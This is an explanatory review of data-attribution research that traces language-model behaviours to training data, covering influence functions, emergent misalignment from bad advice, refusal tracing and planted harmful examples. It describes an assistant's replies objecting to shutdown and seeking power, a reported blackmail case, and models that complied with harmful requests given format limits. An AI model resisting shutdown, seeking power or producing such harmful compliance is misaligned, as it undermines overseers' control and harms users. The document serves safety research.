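For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little or no connection to its meaning. One described how Anglican churches in the American colonies had become used to "existing under their own authority". Another argued that an Israeli government without a majority had no right to continue existing.

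For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which Hal, a ship's computer, is sorry that the crew cannot stay. The next most influential described a man lying in the desert who expects to die of thirst or snakebite. Both passages have few words in common with the assistant's reply, but they share its theme of wanting to go on living, even though the second is about a human.

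The other queries show a similar contrast. The table describes passages that Grosse and colleagues chose to display, most of which ranked at or near the top. The number in parentheses is an estimate of how much one more copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole answer.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant rejects a deal that trades some harm for more helpfulness | A comment on parody that contains the phrase "race to the bottom" (0.68) | An article on designing safe goals for AI agents (0.13) |
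| An assistant plans paperclip production as a superintelligent agent would | The word "paper", repeated hundreds of times (0.91) | An article on whether a self-aware AI would hide its abilities (0.08) |
| An assistant says its goal is to gain power and survive | Notes on a Minecraft server where players must survive and defend themselves (0.23) | An article on why a machine with a goal might disable its off switch (0.09) |
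| A word problem about selling clips | A legal dispute about clips on an elevator cable (0.41) | A worked explanation of the average number of friends people have (0.08) |

Translated queries give stronger evidence of abstract influence because they share few words with the English training passages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown query and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of it. The passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

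The contrast in the table calls for caution because all the models received the same answers, written by a larger, fine-tuned assistant. An 810-million-parameter model would rarely write such answers itself, and when a model assigns a text low probability, rare words in it can dominate the gradient. Some of the word matching may therefore come from giving a small model a large model's answer.

The researchers also set aside passages whose influence was concentrated in a handful of tokens, because these usually looked irrelevant. They did not know whether this influence was real or an error of the method. If some of it was real, the lists make influence look more thematic than it is.

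The ranking also depends on which layers the calculation covers. For the answer about gaining power, using only the top third of the 52-billion-parameter model's layers gave a management text on how organizations "survive and thrive", which matched a phrase in the answer. Using only the middle third gave the article about the off switch. Across many queries, influence was spread about evenly over the layers, but the middle layers produced the most abstract matches, and influence on quotations and simple facts was mainly in the upper layers. A single answer can have both surface and abstract influences, and a method that covers only the last layer would mostly pick up shared wording.

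### Many small contributions

A small fraction of passages had far more influence than the rest, but none came close to explaining an answer alone. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. But in a scan of 5 million passages, the top 1% is 50,000 passages. Grosse and colleagues plotted the scores for eight queries in the largest model. No passage had an influence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. A score of 0.1 means another copy of the passage would make the answer about 10% more probable, a small effect for a long answer whose probability is tiny to begin with.

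The highest scores followed a power law, in which very large values are rare, but much more common than in a bell curve. For the shutdown query, the fitted curve had such a heavy tail that its standard deviation was infinite, so a larger scan would probably keep finding passages more influential than any found so far. The team searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so the story about Hal, the most influential passage in the sample, is probably not the most influential in the whole corpus.

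To check that their method could detect copying, the researchers ran it on six famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*. The 100 most influential texts for each contained nearly identical passages. The researchers found no such matches for the assistant's ordinary answers, even with the keyword filter. This is good evidence that the assistant didn't copy those answers word for word, although the model may have memorized text in ways that are harder to recognize.

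### Word order

One result seems to conflict with the picture of abstract learning. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", scored only on the name, the influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name.

To test this, Grosse and colleagues wrote training sentences about an invented country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Sentences that put the office before the name strongly influenced the model's ability to complete the fact, even when the researchers reworded them considerably. Sentences that put the name first had much less influence. Deleting the office from these reversed sentences did not change their influence, so it came from the name, not the fact.

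The same happened with translation. A text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. With the order reversed, the influence fell to 0.030, little more than the 0.020 for Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model represents the words so far in its lower layers and forms predictions in its upper layers. Learning to predict "George Washington" after a description of him would then change different weights from learning to predict the description after his name.

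If this applies to refusals, a dialogue in which a refusal follows a harmful request should contribute more than a policy document that announces a refusal and then lists the requests it covers. Grosse and colleagues did not test this, and they note that a full training run might teach a model to connect the two orders in ways that influence functions miss.

### Imitation or planning

An assistant that objects to being shut down might be imitating characters it has read about. Or it might have worked out that it cannot achieve its goals if someone turns it off. The second possibility would be more worrying, because a planning system could find ways to resist shutdown that don't appear in any story.

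Grosse and colleagues concluded that imitation explained the model's answers better than planning did. The influential passages for the shutdown query were largely science fiction about AIs with humanlike feelings, often including a wish to survive. For the paperclip and power-seeking answers, they were almost entirely articles about the dangers of powerful AI. None of the passages contained sentences nearly identical to the answers, so the model seems to have imitated themes and characters. If planning had produced the answers, the researchers would have expected to find influential texts about complex plans, but they found none.

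They call this weak evidence, because a general ability to plan could come from so many texts that none of them would rank highly. That seems right. The argument also depends on the query, which was the text of a reply and not a series of actions. A model can write a line of dialogue about survival without planning anything, so we would expect science fiction to be among the most influential texts for such a reply whether or not the model could plan.

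The study covered only pretrained models, while the answers came from an assistant that had also been fine-tuned. Its results therefore concern why the base model could produce such a reply, not why the assistant gave it instead of agreeing to be shut down. All four models were also smaller than the one behind the assistant, and influence changed so much with size that Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the larger model. Kutasov and colleagues later suspected that science fiction contributed to Claude's blackmail, which fits these findings, but neither team retrained a model without the fiction.

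### Facts and procedures

Mathematics makes it easier to tell a shared idea from shared words, because the same procedure applies to different numbers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues compared how two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations. For each question, they ranked 5 million pretraining passages (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their EK-FAC influence on the model's full answer, including its written steps.

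If a model retrieved its answers from its training data, the passages that most influenced those answers should contain them. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential passages for 55% of the 7-billion-parameter model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

The influential passages often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions in the larger model, and 16 of the 20 in the smaller one, the top 100 passages included a formula or code for finding a slope. Passages that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, while different factual questions mostly depended on different passages.

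Questions of the same type also look alike, which could produce this correlation without any shared procedure. Ruis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with questions that had similar wording but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They still think the format of the written steps explains part of the correlation.

The main weakness is that the sample covered a small part of the pretraining data, so the models might have learned their answers from passages outside it. This objection is much weaker for arithmetic, because a search of part of the sample found passages with the answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 questions, and these passages were not among the 500 most influential. For slopes and equations, the search found the answers to only three steps, so the absence of such answers from the most influential passages may just mean that the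 sample contained few of them.

A similar experiment on refusal would check whether the same training examples influence refusals of very different requests, such as forging a check and building a bomb. The control would matter even more than in mathematics because refusals often begin with the same apology, which could make their influence scores correlate even if the model had learned nothing general about harm. A researcher would need to compare the refusals with apologies in harmless situations, such as when an assistant says it cannot open a file.

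### Why keyword search is better at finding facts

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that when a model correctly states a fact, such as that an orchestra comes from Germany, the most influential training text often does not contain that fact. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and used TrackStar to search all 365 million passages, with no sampling or keyword filter. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

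*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* compares TrackStar with methods that use only the text, on about 5,400 facts. It reports how often the ten highest-ranked passages included one that supported the fact. It also reports the tail-patch score, which is the rise in the correct answer's probability after one extra training step on each passage.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
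|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Similarity of meaning | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Dot product of gradients | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

TrackStar was much better than keyword search at finding passages that make the model more likely to output a fact, but much worse at finding passages that state the fact.

One interpretation is that a model can learn to guess a fact from indirect evidence. When the model said that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the nationality the name suggests. In another case, the model had to name a Dutch writer's native language, and the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences known to state each fact raised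 its probability by 0.52%, while the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

Alternatively, the method may fail to find the true source. Some top passages were plainly irrelevant, such as a gaming podcast retrieved for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit. Chang and colleagues also found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts (at least 10,000 mentions in the training data) than for moderately common ones. They suspect that the model learned these facts early, which left only small gradients in the finished model. Yu and colleagues later reduced this problem with log-odds gradients.

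The one-step test also favors TrackStar, because it starts from the same finished model whose gradients TrackStar uses. TrackStar should therefore do well on the test even if its scores are weak evidence of which passages taught the model the fact during training.

So the gap seems to be partly real and partly a failure of the method. The indirect evidence about names and birthplaces is believable, since people guess in the same way. But a low influence score for a passage that states a fact does not show that the model learned the fact elsewhere. Stock refusals could also get low scores even if the model learned from them. A list of influential examples would then omit them and make the model's refusal look more abstract than it is.

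TrackStar found more supporting passages as models grew and as training went on. Grosse and colleagues found that influence becomes more abstract in larger models. These findings are compatible because in both studies, influence in larger models depended more on what a passage meant and less on incidental words. For a factual question, the passage closest in meaning is often one that states the fact.

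### Grouping documents by topic and format

Scores for individual documents are noisy, and a researcher who reads only a few dozen documents can easily see the pattern they expect. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead averaged the scores over large groups of documents. They used an automatic classifier to sort the pretraining documents of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gave 576 groups, such as political news or health questions and answers. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, 5.68 million altogether, and used TrackStar to measure each document's influence on four sets of test questions.

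Each of the four tests covered either reasoning or knowledge, in either social or scientific subjects. SocialIQA tests reasoning about people's feelings and motives in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two test factual knowledge, one of social science and the other of science and mathematics.

Social reasoning was the exception. Across the 576 groups, its pattern of influence correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with the other three patterns, which correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. So knowledge of social science drew on much the same kinds of text as science did, mainly technical documentation and academic writing. Social reasoning drew more on literature, writing about family and friends, and formats in which people answer one another.

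One group had an outsized effect on this result. It consisted mostly of short questions and answers from book clubs, though the classifier had labeled it as literature in a customer-support format. Its average influence on social reasoning was 16 standard deviations above that of the typical group. With 576 groups, a score that extreme accounts for 44% of the variation in the social-reasoning pattern. By a calculation from the published scores, leaving this group out would raise the three low correlations to about 0.35 to 0.37. Social reasoning would still be distinct, but less so than the original figures suggest.

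Matlin and colleagues also report the average influence per document, not the total for each group. The book-club group has about 34,000 documents in the whole corpus, while the scientific-papers group has 44 million. The papers would contribute more in total even if each had only a thousandth of the influence of a book-club document. The results therefore show which kinds of text are most useful per document for a skill, but not which kinds contributed most to it in total.

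The team tested whether the scores reflected real causes by using unlearning, further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents. Within each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones. The table gives the median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning the influential documents, taken from Matlin and colleagues' project page.

| Test | Extra loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
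|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science and mathematics knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The unlearning check supported the pattern for social reasoning but gave little support to the other three. For science reasoning, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. Both sets of documents always came from the same topic, so the comparison mainly tests the ranking of documents within a topic. It is weaker evidence on whether one topic matters more than another, such as literature over health, which is what the grouped results are about. Unlearning also alters a finished model, so it cannot show what the model would have learned from a corpus without those documents.

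The team repeated the work on two other models with public training data. Unlearning again had selective effects, but the pattern of influential groups depended on the model and its corpus. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), by Ai2, the institute that built Olmo 3, therefore warns against treating the results as a simple recipe, such as adding more literature to improve social reasoning.

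Averaging makes weak but widespread effects visible. If one kind of document scores 0.05 standard deviations higher on average than other documents, nobody could see this by reading the top of a list. With 10,000 documents in a group, the standard error of the average is 0.01 standard deviations, so the difference would be clear. Grouping also forces researchers to count every document in a category, not just the memorable ones.

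Averaging scores over a large group of documents can hide a small, powerful source. Suppose 20,000 stories about defiant AIs were the main reason a model resisted shutdown, and all of them belonged to the literary creative writing group, which has 10.7 million documents in Olmo 3's corpus. A sample of 10,000 documents from that group would contain about 19 of the stories. Even if each scored five standard deviations above average, they would raise the group's average by about 0.01 standard deviations, no more than its standard error. Researchers could instead define groups around the behavior, such as fiction about AIs or dialogues in which someone declines a request, but they would then have to guess in advance where the behavior came from.

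## Attributing refusal and misalignment

Researchers can trace a model's answer to a factual question by using the probability of the right answer as the query. Refusal of harmful requests is harder to measure because it is a disposition that covers many kinds of requests and many ways of declining them. Computing an influence score requires a single number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, but the refusal rate on a benchmark changes in jumps. If a model always gives its most probable answer, a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every answer the same, so the gradient of the refusal rate is usually zero. Researchers therefore trace a substitute for the disposition.

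### Four ways to measure a behavior

The simplest substitute is the log-probability of one answer, such as "I can't help with that." Much of that probability comes from things unrelated to harm, such as English grammar and a polite tone, so training examples that teach those things can score highly. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, found that long harmful answers make especially noisy queries because they contain a few unsafe words among many ordinary ones.

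Averaging over many answers does not solve the problem. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) scored a billion tokens of web text by their average influence on a large set of toxic sentences. Removing up to 10% of the text, highest scores first, and retraining a small model reduced its toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the text reduced toxicity by a third but also lowered the model's accuracy on a word-prediction test by 13%.

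A contrast between two answers cancels much of what they share. For a request *x*, the researcher measures

$$f(\theta) = \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{comply}}\mid x)$$

Suppose another copy of a training example would raise the log-probability of refusing by 0.05 and that of complying by 0.04. The example's influence on the refusal is 0.05, but its influence on the contrast, the difference between the two log-probabilities, is 0.01. The contrast still reflects every difference between the two answers, so if the refusal is one line long and the helpful answer fills a page, examples that teach short answers will also score highly.

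Another option is the weighted query that Quirke and colleagues' library supports, in which a second model, the judge, rates sampled answers. If *s*(*y*) is the judge's rating of answer *y*, the average rating and its gradient are

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,s(y), \qquad \nabla J = \mathbb{E}_y\big[(s(y)-\bar s)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\bar s$ is the average rating for that prompt. Subtracting it reduces noise and gives answers rated above average the opposite sign from those rated below. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the model's own answers. This measurement is closer to the disposition than the log-probability of any chosen answer, since it covers whatever the model actually writes. Its quality is limited by the judge and the selection of prompts.

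The remaining option is to measure the model's activations, which form a list of numbers at each layer. A trait such as malice often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. One way to find this direction is to subtract the average activations on texts without the trait from the average on texts with it. How far the activations extend in that direction then serves as the measure of behavior, whatever words the model uses. However, the direction may represent malice as a topic rather than a tendency to act maliciously.

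### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

Most attribution experiments on misalignment use emergent misalignment, because it is easy to produce and the training sets are small enough for repeated retraining. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on insecure code or wrong medical advice can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Harmless versions of the same datasets do not have this effect. Betley and colleagues, who first described the effect in 2025, also found that it did not appear when the prompts explained that the insecure code was for teaching. One hypothesis is that the bad examples strengthen a malicious persona the model learned in earlier training.

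*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, by a team at the research group EleutherAI, tests whether all the bad examples contribute equally. The team used three datasets of about 6,000 examples each, with wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples from one dataset and asked it 44 other questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and whether someone can go scuba diving without training. A judge model rated ten answers to each question from 0 to 9, and the team counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned. For their query, they subtracted each question's average rating from the ratings of its answers, then weighted the gradients of those answers by the differences.

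They then removed a fifth of the career advice and retrained, using 12 runs per condition to average out random variation. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers.

| Fifth of the career advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
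| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The misalignment rate differed by almost 15 percentage points depending on whether the most or the least influential examples were removed. Both groups were the same size, so this gap is good evidence that the scores reflect real differences. But no small group of examples was responsible for the misalignment, since two in five answers were still misaligned after the most influential fifth was removed.

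Training on small parts of the data made the differences larger. One selection of 5% of the examples, about 300, produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another of the same size produced 20%. The team also sorted the data by influence into ten equal groups and trained on each group alone. Compared with a random tenth, the top group raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points and the bottom group lowered it by about 20. The full dataset is apparently so redundant that the remaining examples largely make up for any that are missing.

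Some of the difference may reflect how well the models learned to give bad career advice. Training on the least influential fifth lowered the rate of misaligned answers to career questions from about 95% to just under 80%.

The queries came from the same 44 questions that the team used to measure misalignment, which could have made the scores look better than they are. But queries built from half of the questions worked about as well. Scores based on one type of question, such as questions about the model's worldview, also predicted misalignment on the other types. The judge-weighted query therefore seems to capture a broad tendency.

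The main experiment was a hard test for WildGuard because it correctly labeled every example as unsafe, so only its confidence could be used to rank them. In a second experiment, the team mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 92% for the influence scores. Yet removing the most influential fifth of the examples reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful. How harmful an example looks is therefore an imperfect guide to how much misalignment it causes.

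Many of the most influential career answers are absurd. One tells a person returning to work after a three-year break to claim they were undercover for an intelligence agency. Another recommends a typewriting certification to someone who wants to work in software. The least influential answers are often merely poor, such as one suggesting beginner Excel classes to an analyst with nine years of experience. Overconfidence and obvious wrongness correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by these qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence did. The team has no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

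All 11 models in the study became misaligned after training on bad advice, but the most influential examples varied from one model to another. For advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, it was sometimes negative. Two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation between runs explains only a small part of the difference between models. Models from the same family did not clearly have more similar scores. When the team filtered Olmo's data using scores from Qwen and Llama models, the gap in results between removing the most and the least influential examples was usually smaller than with Olmo's own scores. Another model's scores are therefore of some use, but some of the examples they rank highest will not be among the most influential for the model being studied.

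### Tracing a direction inside the model

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, calculate influence on a direction inside the model instead of on an answer. If $a_\ell(x)$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ and *v* is the direction for a trait, the measured behavior is

$$f_v(x) = v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta)$$

and the influence of a training example *z*, with the sign convention used for influence functions above, is

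$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

Only the first gradient differs from the standard formula. The calculation still needs a test prompt and answer *x*, because a direction has no gradient until the model processes some text.

One example shows why measuring influence on an "evil" direction can help. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and it also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. The standard influence function pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Influence on the "evil" direction pointed instead to examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, most of which came from the harmful half of the data.

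Kowal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves were extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to grade-school math problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples, removed those ranked highest or lowest, and retrained. A judge then rated how "evil" the retrained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

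Concept Influence changed the evil rating more than standard influence functions did on all four datasets. Small selections of data again had large effects. The model trained on the whole insecure-code dataset had an evil rating of about 1, while one trained on only the most influential examples had about 10. Concept Influence also did better than standard influence functions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and in tests on a Llama model.

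The standard influence functions in this comparison used the gradients of up to five of the model's most evil answers and subtracted nothing for harmless ones, so they had the weakness that a contrast or a judge-weighted query is meant to fix. The results show that a direction is better than a few raw answers, but not whether it is better than the kind of query the EleutherAI team used.

On three of the four datasets, the two methods' scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45. The methods used the same model, training data and curvature approximation, and differed only in the behavior they measured. A list of the examples that "made the model evil" therefore depends heavily on how the researcher measured evil.

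### Faster approximations and where they fail

Concept Influence takes as long to compute as a standard influence function. Kowal and colleagues derive two faster methods by simplifying it step by step. They first ignore the curvature, setting *H* to the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the score then becomes

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -v^\top M\, \nabla_{a_\ell} L(z)$$

where *M* describes how the parameters connect the activations on the test text to those on the training text. They replace *M* with the identity matrix as well. Finally, they replace the loss gradient with the difference between the activations on the training answer, *y*, and on the answer the model would have given by itself, *y*′:

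$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{diff}}(z) = v^\top\big[a_\ell(x,y) - a_\ell(x,y')\big]$$

This is the projection difference, a score researchers had already used to predict how fine-tuning data would change a model's personality. Also dropping the second term gives the vector filter, which measures how strongly the training text activates the direction.

| Method | Time for 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|
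| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The vector filter is 20 times faster than the influence function. The advantage would be larger with the preparation of the curvature matrix included.

The vector filter achieves these savings by ignoring how training on the example would change the model. It would give a high score to a text full of malice even if the model already wrote that way and would learn nothing from it. Of the three senses of origin, the filter measures resemblance, in the model's internal representation rather than in words.

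The approximations did well when the harmful training data resembled the evaluation. On the medical advice and opinion datasets, they were better than standard influence functions at finding the examples behind the evil trait, and projection difference was the best method for tracing sycophancy. But wrong answers to math problems do not look evil, and on that data the vector filter sometimes failed completely and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend the slower gradient methods when the training data bears little resemblance to the behavior.

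Attribution is most needed when the training data that causes misalignment doesn't look harmful. Someone reading the data could find malicious opinions without attribution scores, but would be unlikely to suspect that arithmetic errors had made a model malicious.

The methods were also tested on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result, although it needed the least compute. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of data it ranked safest produced the same score of 67 and an evil rating of 0.8. However, all the evil ratings were close to zero on a 100-point scale, so there was little harmful behavior to trace.

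### Refusal in a small Llama model

Habibi and colleagues' method, Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution, is one of the few that researchers have applied to refusal. It traces a simple statistical model of when the language model refuses, rather than the refusals themselves. To build this model, they use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. They chose 75 features that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, then fitted a regression that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from them:

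$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

*X* contains the features for each prompt, *Y* contains the log-probabilities, and *W* has one weight per feature. A positive weight means the feature predicts refusal.

The researchers then take one training step on a single example and calculate how *W* changes. The example can affect *W* by changing how the model represents the prompts (*X*) or how likely it is to refuse them (*Y*). The researchers study 200 examples: 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones.

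One training example teaches the model to refuse the request "Compose a story about murdering a warthog". As expected, it strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes. But it also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature that responds to descriptions of religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and a feature that responds to requests about copyright permission. Training on one refusal can therefore change how a model treats unrelated requests.

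*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports a similar spread while fine-tuning a small Qwen model to refuse. Early in training, the model became more likely to refuse even ordinary prompts. The paper uses a gradient-based measure of how strongly training on one prompt carries over to another. Throughout training, this measure was particularly high between toxic prompts and harmless ones that only sound toxic.

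The regression that Habibi and colleagues trace predicts refusal poorly. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it was 69.6% accurate, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been 68.0% accurate. It beat guessing by more on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9% against 50%. Most of its largest weights are negative, so those features predict compliance. They include some features that respond to stereotypes about protected groups, which the model often failed to refuse.

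Their choice of which words to measure was more reasonable. They estimate that "I can't" covers about 88% of the model's refusals, so the extremely low cutoff mentioned earlier probably comes from the regression rather than from the model refusing in other words.

The overall influence score multiplies the change in each weight by that weight's current value, then adds up the results. It is positive when an example reinforces the existing pattern, whether that pattern is refusing or complying. A high score therefore does not mean the example taught the model to refuse.

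Habibi and colleagues also tested whether removing poorly targeted examples improves training. One version removed examples by a numerical rule, and in another a person reviewed the flagged examples and decided which to remove. The table gives the number of refusals for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
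|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Examples removed by rule | 96 | 36 |
| Examples removed after human review | 96 | 28 |

The numerical rule made almost no difference. Human review prevented ten unnecessary refusals but also one necessary refusal. However, each version was trained only once, and there was no comparison with removing random examples. If the reviewer removed more refusals than helpful answers, the model would probably have refused less often whichever refusals were removed. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the result as preliminary.

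### Toxic text and planted examples

Coalson and colleagues improved their results on toxicity by changing both the query and the treatment of the data. IF-Guide, their method, subtracts the average gradient of non-toxic sentences from that of toxic ones, then scores individual tokens. It selects about 2% of the training tokens, and training then makes these tokens less likely instead of more likely:

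$$L = -\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j}) + \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

*T* is the set of selected tokens, and λ is the strength of the penalty, which they set to 1.

Across four models with up to about a billion parameters, IF-Guide reduced the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4, but it also made the models 1 to 6 percentage points less accurate at predicting the last word of a passage. Removing toxic documents with a classifier reduced the share of such prompts by less than half. Some of IF-Guide's advantage may come from its training penalty rather than from better attribution, because IF-Guide trained the models against toxic text while the classifier only removed it. Training against a token can also suppress toxic language that the model learned from other text.

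Scores from a 160-million-parameter model worked about as well as those from larger ones. This differs from the weak transfer in the bad-advice study, perhaps because different models learn offensive language from much the same words.

Pan and colleagues tried to find unsafe examples they had hidden in ordinary training data. In one test, they added 97 harmful chatbot exchanges to about 41,600 harmless conversations. To avoid the noise of long answers, their query was a few known unsafe training examples that a classifier had flagged and people had checked. Using gradients from Llama-3-8B, their method scored 52.0 at finding the other harmful exchanges, against 44.5 for WildGuard, on a measure that combines precision and recall. In a second test with more explicit harm, WildGuard scored higher, with 85.9 against 74.1.

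When they removed the 100 highest-ranked examples and retrained, their method produced the safest models in both tests, even where WildGuard had found more of the hidden examples. This agrees with the EleutherAI team's finding that the most harmful-looking examples do not always matter most. But the tests had only 30 and 20 prompts. In the second test, the retrained Llama model complied with one harmful prompt after filtering by attribution and three after filtering by WildGuard, a difference that could easily be chance.

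Other benchmarks also use planted examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests attribution on harmful data, hidden triggers and false knowledge that the researchers inserted. In the *DATE-LM* (2025) setting with the most uniform data, removing the 30 examples that a gradient method ranked highest improved safety more than removing WildGuard's top 30. Planted examples give researchers a known answer to check against, but they are probably easier to find than the causes of behavior that nobody intended.

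### An unplanned failure in preference training

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studies a failure that nobody had deliberately introduced. After preference training on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, when they included an instruction about format. For example, it still refused to give false information about a competitor, but complied when the request set a limit of 50 words.

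To find the cause, they compared the activations for a compliant answer with those for a refusal, and averaged the difference over 150 such requests. They then looked for training pairs whose accepted and rejected answers differed in the same direction. The top pairs came mostly from crude or sexual requests with detailed style instructions. In these pairs the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused, and many of the pairs looked mislabeled.

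Xiao and Aranguri retrained the model after each of three changes to the 378,000 pairs and measured its harmful answers to 120 new prompts.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in highly ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from 4 of the 20 models that generated it | 84% |

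Their ranking beat both a gradient method and an LLM judge when they removed 30,000 pairs, though the alternatives did better for the smallest removals. Scoring the whole dataset took about 12 GPU-hours, versus 128 for the gradient method. The effect of swapping the answers is especially good evidence because the prompts and texts stayed the same and only the preference changed. Removing whole sources worked better still, so some of the responsible pairs probably ranked too low for the first change to reach them.

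The problem may be common. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that preference training on two public datasets improved other models' general performance but made them less resistant to certain harmful requests.

### Why safe behavior is harder to trace

Nearly all of these experiments traced harmful behavior. There is little direct evidence about the training examples behind refusals, apart from Habibi and colleagues' work and the experiments in which Luo and colleagues rewrote answers. One reason is that researchers can plant harmful examples and check whether a method finds them, whereas no dataset comes with labels for the examples that taught a model to be careful.

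Gradient-based attribution also becomes less informative as a model refuses more reliably. Suppose a model refuses a request in all ten sampled answers and the judge rates each refusal 9. Subtracting the average rating makes every weight zero, so the query's gradient is zero and every training example gets a score of zero. Using the log-probability of a refusal has a similar problem, because its gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1. A researcher could use borderline requests that the model sometimes answers, but the training examples that matter there may differ from those behind its firmest refusals.

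Contrasts and internal directions still have gradients when the model always refuses. But a direction that separates refusals from helpful answers may represent the apology that refusals share instead of the decision not to help. The harmful answers in the bad-advice study had much less wording in common than refusals do.

Tracing harmful behavior also supports a narrower claim. If removing certain examples makes a model less harmful, a developer knows that those examples contributed to the harm and can leave them out. This does not establish that a model is safe because of what it learned from certain data. To support that claim, the developer would need to remove or change that data and show that refusals become weaker across many kinds of requests, and by more than after an equally large random change.

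In the bad-advice study, more than half of Olmo 3's answers were not misaligned even after the model was trained further on 5,900 examples, all of them bad career advice. None of those examples can explain the better behavior, because the model had learned it in earlier stages of training, which the study did not search.

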